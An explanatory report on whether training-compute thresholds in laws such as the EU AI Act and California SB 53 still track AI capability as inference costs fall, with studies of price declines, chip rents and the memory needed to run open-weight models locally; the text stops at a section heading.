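# Do compute thresholds still indicate AI capability as inference gets cheaper?

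## What is a compute threshold, and why measure computation?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation at which a legal rule starts to apply. Governments use these thresholds to decide which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to report to a regulator, and which computer chips a company needs a licence to export. They use computation, or "compute", as a proxy for what an AI system can do because it is much easier to measure. The thresholds for developers are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and those for exports are based on how fast a chip works.

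### Training, inference and the counting of operations

A language model consists largely of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training. In the first and longest phase, pre-training, the model processes a huge quantity of text split into tokens, each about a word or part of one. It predicts each token from the ones before, and the developer adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. Shorter phases follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and shifts the parameters towards what scored well. Inference means running the finished model, which answers a user's prompt token by token with its parameters fixed.

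Both activities consist of arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; by the same analogy, a chip's performance is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

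For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, two numbers are enough to estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. Running a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for AI developers, works the formula for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

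6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can also calculate the total from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, that is roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

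Regulators and researchers disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute when they wrote. The European Commission counts nearly everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training text and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But the Commission excludes failed experiments, safety testing and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

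### Thresholds on training compute

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the law, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The provider may then argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties for systemic-risk models no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose.

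These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to exceed the compute threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

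In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher. Companies had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and report how they secured them and what their safety tests found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold was later adopted in state law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers of such models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish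 and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

New York has nearly copied California's law. The New York State Senate's bill text contains the same 10^26 definition and the same revenue tier. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives 1 January 2027 as the New York law's effective date. Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, but so far without a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November.

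| Law | Training-compute line | What follows for the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative, from non-binding guidelines) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption the provider can contest) | Notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
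| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published risk plan above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California, with additional ownership disclosures | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

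### Thresholds on chips

Export controls deal in speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes them, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so a chip's speed depends on the bit length. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives the same score. Multiplying by bit length therefore keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful when its maker quotes the 8-bit speed. The older A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 5,000. BIS has changed the limits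 it sets in these units more than once.

TPP measures the performance of a single chip and doesn't limit the total computation a buyer can perform. One H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed would take about 640 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, but ten thousand of them would take a little over three weeks. A buyer can therefore make up for slower chips by using more of them or running them longer, though this requires more money, electricity and engineering.

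Order 14110 also set a threshold for whole computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives it as more than 10^20 operations per second, together with networking above 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that computing speed at 16-bit precision. Heim and Koessler point out that such a threshold applies to possessing the machines, which can be used to train models or to run them.

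### Why governments chose computation

The main reason to measure training compute is that a model's average prediction error, called loss, falls smoothly as compute rises. Researchers found this pattern by training series of increasingly large models. The relationships, called scaling laws, are usually power laws. Loss has a floor that no amount of training removes, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above that floor by roughly the same fraction. So a developer who knows the size of a training run can forecast the model's loss before the run begins.

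Loss, however, is a technical score, and regulators worry about what people can do with a model. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but the correlations weaken along the chain. A model's loss can fall gradually while its success at some task rises suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

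Heim and Koessler still defend training compute as a measure on practical grounds. It is a single number that is easy to calculate. A developer knows it before release and can estimate it before training starts, early enough to protect the model from theft during training. It is also hard to manipulate: with the same methods, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can often lower a benchmark score without giving up much capability. Compute also tracks the cost of training. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

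Outsiders can in principle check the figure too. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without looking at the customer's data or code. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing regimes currently rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical means of verification. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they used, let alone disclose it. I therefore think compute could be verifiable under a better regime, but is not yet.

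For chips, a further reason is what the same paper calls excludability. A government can withhold chips in a way that it cannot withhold a published algorithm, because few companies make advanced chips and each one has to be shipped from a factory to a buyer.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude from these strengths and weaknesses that the training threshold should have a limited role. Measures that are easy to take tend to be poor guides to risk, while better ones, such as thorough tests of what a model can do, are slow and expensive. Heim and Koessler therefore propose lighter duties where the measure is less reliable. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should first take inexpensive, reversible steps by notifying the regulator, testing the model, assessing the risks and guarding the parameters in the meantime. The test results should then determine which costly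 safeguards the developer has to keep, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be free to drop the precautions.

Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the site closely only if it does. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although a platform with 44 million users may well do more harm than one with 46 million.

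The argument assumes that regulators run capability tests on the models the filter selects and can interpret the results. If not, they are relying on the filter alone, and its crudeness matters much more. The argument also assumes that the filter misses few dangerous models, since nobody tests the models it excludes.

### What would make the proxy valid

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states the underlying difficulty: most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into those inside and those outside. Some misclassification is therefore certain. A compute threshold is a valid proxy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

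- few dangerous systems fall below the line;
- few harmless systems fall above it;
- both remain true as the technology changes.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. A harmless model above the threshold creates some paperwork for its developer and takes the regulator some hours, while a dangerous model below it may never be examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that people differ in how much of each error they will tolerate, so two regulators with the same evidence could reasonably choose different thresholds.

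A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training compute grows and algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months, and a threshold that once captured only frontier models, meaning the most capable of the day, then includes many ordinary ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 two and a half years later, and a dangerous model could fall below a threshold that would once have included it. Updating the threshold is therefore complicated, because growing compute is a reason to raise it and improving algorithms are a reason to lower it.

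The EU's law has a remedy for each kind of failure. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold and must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. California's law has fewer remedies. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, favouring ones that a developer can apply before training and an outsider can verify, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The law gives no one the power to designate a model below 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

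### Developing, running, and running at scale

Whether a threshold meets those conditions depends on which ability it is supposed to indicate: being the first to develop a capability, running a model that has it, or running that model at scale. These take very different amounts of compute.

Developing a capability for the first time takes a large training run and the experiments that precede it. Running a model takes a machine with enough memory for the parameters and enough speed to answer in a useful time. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example needs 7.6 gigabytes for its parameters at 16 bits each. Inference requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes this model around 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP. Training the model took as much computation as generating ten billion such answers.

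Running at scale means producing those billions of answers, for millions of users or for many automated copies working at once. For a widely used system, the total compute this takes can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. An actor may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a person who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can run it without having trained it but may lack the chips to run it at scale.

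Training thresholds apply to the development of models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold, order 14110 and the emerging British code of practice, and found that inference compute triggers no obligations under any of them. A 10^26 threshold could therefore cover every company that reaches a new capability first without covering anyone who later runs a copy. The EU comes closest to covering scale of use, because its criteria for designating a model include the number of users.

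It is harder to tell which activities a chip threshold restricts, because the same H100 can be used to train a model, run one for a single user, or serve the public alongside thousands of other chips. Limiting its export might delay all three activities or only those that need many chips, depending on how much hardware each requires and what the buyer already owns.

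## How fast is the cost of running a capable model falling?

The cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year since 2024. Published estimates range more widely, from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, because researchers have measured different prices, at different levels of ability and over different periods. How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date depends heavily on the rate. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $1 in three years, while at threefold it will cost about $37. For someone who owns a fixed set of chips, the cost falls at closer to the slower rate, because part of the fall in price comes from newer hardware and thinner profit margins.

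### How researchers measure the fall

Providers sell access to models by the token, with one price for the tokens a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the tokens the model generates (output). Comparing price lists from different years would mislead, since the models have also improved. Researchers therefore hold performance constant:

1. Choose a benchmark, meaning a standard test, and a score on it, usually that of a well-known model.
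2. At each date, find the cheapest model that reaches the score.
3. Plot the logarithm of its price against time, so that a steady rate of decline becomes a straight line.
4. Fit a line to the points and convert its slope into a factor per year.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied this method to six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The original GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows how the price of matching that score changed over time, per million tokens of mixed input and output.

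| Date | Cheapest model reaching 33% | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year based on only the first and last prices. The line fitted to all six prices is steeper, at 40-fold a year, which is the rate Epoch AI published. The fall was uneven. The price dropped by a factor of 12 within a week, when Claude 3 Haiku came out, and then hardly moved between May and December 2024. GPT-4's score was also a fairly low bar, since guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25%.

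Across all six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the price went from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months. The fastest was for the score of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the science questions, where the price went from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That is a 62-fold fall measured at four points, and the annual rate of about 900-fold comes from extending it to a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines all came in the last year of its data and may not continue.

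### Pricing a completed task

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. This began to matter more in late 2024, when developers released reasoning models, which write out long passages of working before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmark runs. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025, took the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied its prices by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They then dropped every model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

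log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at constant performance. Performance enters as the log odds of a correct answer because a score can't rise above 100%. Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 prices, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is compatible with no fall at all. When the group restored the weaker-value models, the estimates dropped to 3.8 for GPQA Diamond, 7.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because many developers design for speed or for abilities that these tests don't measure.

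Failed attempts cost money too. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, accounted for them with a simple ratio:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has an expected cost of 5 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 3 cents and succeeds 90% of the time has an expected cost of 3.3 cents. Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of a correct answer for ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025, using the cost of hiring a human expert for problems that no model could solve more cheaply. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the cost halved every 2.6 months, or fell about 24-fold a year. On the harder AIME 2024 exam, it halved every 7.1 months, or fell about threefold a year.

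The fitted curve has a floor, and these halving times apply only to the part of the cost above it. On simple arithmetic and on knowledge questions, costs dropped sharply with the first few models and then levelled off. The ratio also assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and stop there. If an expert needs an hour to check an answer, that hour may cost far more than the tokens.

Some of the steepest declines have been on difficult coding tasks. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a roughly 60-fold decline each year. Over that period, the cost of matching GPT-4's score fell from about $0.60 per task to $0.0014, using the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B at the end. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the halving time ranges from 1.0 to 2.4 months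 depending on how one fits the trend line, which corresponds to annual declines of 30-fold to more than 3,000-fold. The WeirdML trend also treats models' mid-2025 prices as if they had applied since release. This may exaggerate how fast costs fell for open-weight models, whose hosting often gets cheaper after release.

### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below the top of Epoch AI's range. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start in April 2024, after an early period when costs may have fallen unusually fast.

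The rate of decline also depends on the level of ability. In their data, the price of the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A plausible explanation is that a new capability is expensive at first, because only one or two large models have it, and gets cheaper as smaller models catch up. The price of a level that small models reached long ago has less room to fall. No single annual rate therefore applies to all capabilities, and the recently attained ones, which regulators tend to worry about most, get cheaper fastest.

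Benchmarks may also overstate what cheap models can do. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the group's earlier price study is not ideal evidence, because it left out reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to contamination, where test questions end up in training data. It adds that models distilled from larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A cheap model with GPT-4's score may therefore be unable to do everything GPT-4 could. The article estimates, very roughly, that costs fall five- to tenfold per year. That agrees with Gundlach and colleagues and is the best supported range for the period since 2024.

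Estimated price declines are much slower when a study doesn't hold quality constant. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. Even the fastest of these declines is less than twofold a year, but the models in each tier improved greatly over the period. Du also defined the tiers partly by price, so a model that becomes very cheap counts towards a lower tier instead of pulling down the average of its old one. The figures therefore describe what customers pay for the economy, standard or best product of the day, not the price of a fixed capability.

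### Token prices, task costs and providers' costs

Token prices continued to fall in 2026. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms pay for tokens had fallen 41% since March, according to data from the financial technology company Ramp. At that pace, the price would fall nearly threefold in a year. The effective price also falls when firms switch to cheaper models, so it doesn't isolate the price of a fixed capability. In October, Phillips (2026) found in *The AI boom has a new complication* that public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply in recent months, though no single index covers the whole market.

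Individual price lists have changed very unevenly. According to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by only 20%.

A customer's cost for a finished task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. The Brooks Review's *LLM vIPD* (2026) estimated both for the tasks in a widely used index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It partly inferred the token counts and left out input costs, so small differences between its estimates mean little.

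| Model, August 2026 | Index score | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens per task | Output cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | $0.28 | 78,000 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $15 | 48,000 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $30 | 26,000 | $0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $50 | 32,000 | $1.61 |

Tokens from Kimi K3 cost half as much as tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used nearly twice as many, so a task cost almost the same with either model. Longer outputs can make a task more expensive despite a price cut. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on the same index, against $3.14 for Fable 5. Anthropic had cut its charge for storing input for reuse by 75%, but the new model's longer reasoning and answers added more to the cost than the cut saved.

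Agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks in many steps, use even more tokens. According to Business Standard's *Tokens to usage*, they use 10 to 100 times as many as a chatbot. The type of token also affects the cost. In an earlier analysis of open-weight models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, and the tokens a reasoning model generates while working through a problem count as output.

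The cost of a task sometimes falls faster than the price of a token. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only threefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens 20% below its predecessor's in November and that, by the company's own results, the new model cost less than a third as much to run on a test of professional work.

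A provider's cost is harder to observe than its price, and can be higher or lower. Epoch AI guesses in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on its GPT models, while the Chinese company Moonshot sells the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) describes AI companies setting prices below cost to attract customers, with investors covering the difference. An 80% price cut on an existing model like Luna could therefore mean that OpenAI found a cheaper way to run it, accepted a smaller margin, or both.

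Open-weight models offer the best available view of real costs. Any company with suitable chips can host one, so competition should push the lowest price towards the cost of running it. The method isn't perfect, because the cheapest host may offer slow service or sell at a loss for a while. (Gundlach and colleagues excluded models offered for free, which they took to be promotions.)

### What makes running a model cheaper, and for whom

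Gundlach and colleagues used this feature of open-weight models to separate the causes of the fall in price. They attributed the decline in open-weight prices to technical progress, and any faster decline across the whole market to competition. They then divided the open-weight rate by 1.43, assuming that the hardware needed for a given amount of computation gets 30% cheaper each year. They call the remaining decline, about threefold a year, algorithmic progress. Their estimates imply the following split, where the three causes multiply to give the total.

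| Cause of the annual fall, 2024–2025 | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, including smaller models | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The two algorithmic estimates agree closely, but each has a wide error range, from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. They also apply only to the models that offered the best value at the time. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

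"Algorithms" here covers any improvement other than hardware. A large part is that developers now reach a given quality with fewer active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. They can distill a larger model into a smaller one, or train a small model on far more text than they otherwise would, which takes more compute in training but less when the model runs. They can also use a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which Du equates to an 18-fold cut in computation.

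Better software also lowers the cost per parameter. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this lets the same chips process 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens overall. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, so each task takes fewer tokens.

These causes benefit different people. Competition lowers prices for customers who buy tokens, but doesn't help people who run models on their own machines. Cheaper hardware helps only those who buy or rent it. Smaller models and better software help anyone who can download them, even someone with old chips, provided the model fits in memory. For someone with old chips, the annual gain is therefore closer to threefold than tenfold. After three years of threefold gains, the same chips could do about 27 times as much work of a given quality.

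Even threefold may be too high for a single user, since some of the software savings depend on serving many people at once. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A data centre can spread each read over hundreds of requests, which a person running one conversation on one machine can't do. In Epoch AI's calculation for a system of 72 recent Nvidia chips, total output keeps rising until about 870 people use it at once.

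Rising hardware prices have recently pushed up the cost of running a model. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for Nvidia's H200 chips rose 160% between January and October 2026, and those for the older H100 rose 35%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Customers were actually paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), well above the optimistic $1.80 in Heim and Koessler's estimate of training costs. The purchase price of the RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia workstation card, rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, which cites a shortage of memory chips. Anyone who already owned chips avoided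 these increases and still benefited from better models.

The fall may also slow. Competition can reduce a price only until it reaches the provider's cost. Epoch AI expects that models below some number of parameters will lack strong general ability at multi-step tasks, however well developers distil them. Nobody has established that number.

### The newest models cost more to use

Each level of performance gets cheaper after someone first reaches it, but reaching the next level has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while tokens get cheaper. In their hypothetical example, token prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the top score costs ten times as much as before. Holding the cost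 of a run constant roughly halved the rate at which scores improved on the science questions, but made much less difference on mathematics and coding.

Anthropic's prices show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* (The Decoder) compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, previously the company's leading model. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. A full run of the Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. The less capable Opus line has since become cheaper, and CodeReport Global lists Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 in October.

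The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will persist. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which in his view helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but long outputs cost money every time the model is used. Epoch AI agrees that the first users of a new capability face high costs, but disputes that those costs last. If replicating a complex piece of software cost $50,000 when a model could first do it, the price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the fastest plausible rate.

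Rising spending on AI is also a poor measure of its value unless the work stays the same. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI with the cost of human labour on tasks collected by the evaluation group METR. Newer models complete longer tasks and cost more to run, but people also charge more for longer tasks. At the task length where each model succeeds half the time, the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen from one frontier model to the next. Capping the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed growth in the length of tasks models could complete.

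A wealthy company or government can use a new capability as soon as it appears. Actors with little money can use it later, once the price has fallen, if the developer sells it to them or an open-weight model catches up.

### A possible shortage of compute

Even if tasks get cheaper, there may not be enough chips for everyone who wants to run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce, assuming that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips were running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together they could generate 20 billion output tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as in a long coding session.

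Epoch AI projected that this capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, based on the tokens that Google and other providers process. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near and would raise the price of tokens from large models, while most users moved to smaller ones. It stressed that the comparison was uncertain, because outsiders don't know the size of the models behind those token counts, and because better efficiency reduces the compute each task needs but also creates new demand.

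By late 2026, the prediction had proved right about chip rents, which rose steeply, as expected in a shortage, but wrong about token prices, which fell on average. Use grew even faster than Epoch AI had assumed, and Tom's Hardware reported a 25-fold increase in a year. Supply also exceeded the forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, although the computing power of its chips had grown only 2.6-fold. Providers could lower token prices while paying more for chips only by running models more efficiently, selling smaller ones or accepting thinner margins, and one can't tell from public prices how much each contributed.

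The number of agents that a given stock of chips can run depends heavily on the model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open-weight models.

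## How modest can the hardware be?

In 2025, a single gaming graphics card could run open-weight models that matched the benchmark scores of the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The gap in everyday use was probably larger, and more recent tests suggest that small models are further behind than those scores implied. The first limit on which models a machine can run is its memory, which has to hold the model's parameters.

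### How much memory a model needs

A byte is eight bits, so the parameters take up:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models with 16 bits per parameter, and users can convert them to use fewer bits. The table applies the formula to a model with 27 billion parameters, a popular size for small open-weight models.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for 27 billion parameters | A machine that could hold them |
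|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | An Nvidia H100, with 80 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| 1 | 3.4 GB | A recent phone |

The machine also needs memory for the conversation. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, to avoid computing them again. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI added up the total for a 27-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB:

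13.6 GiB (parameters) + 6.6 GiB (cache) + 2.0 GiB (other software) = 22.2 GiB

A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB, so the card's 24 GB comes to 22.4 GiB, and the model only just fits. The cache figure assumes 8,000 tokens, but reasoning models can write 20,000 in a single answer, which would take about 15 GiB of cache. On the newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB, answers that long would reduce the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, unless software compresses the cache.

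Model files also tend to be larger than the formula predicts, because a nominally 4-bit model keeps some numbers at higher precision. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters, which should take 12.6 GB. Its 4-bit file is 14.6 GB, according to *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a developer's account of tests on a laptop. Inkling 2 Mini, a model of similar size from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, takes about 20 GB.

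The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a gaming card has, at any of these precisions. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes an earlier model in the same family with about a trillion parameters, published in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. By the formula, the 16-bit version needs about 2,000 GB and the 4-bit version about 500 GB.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

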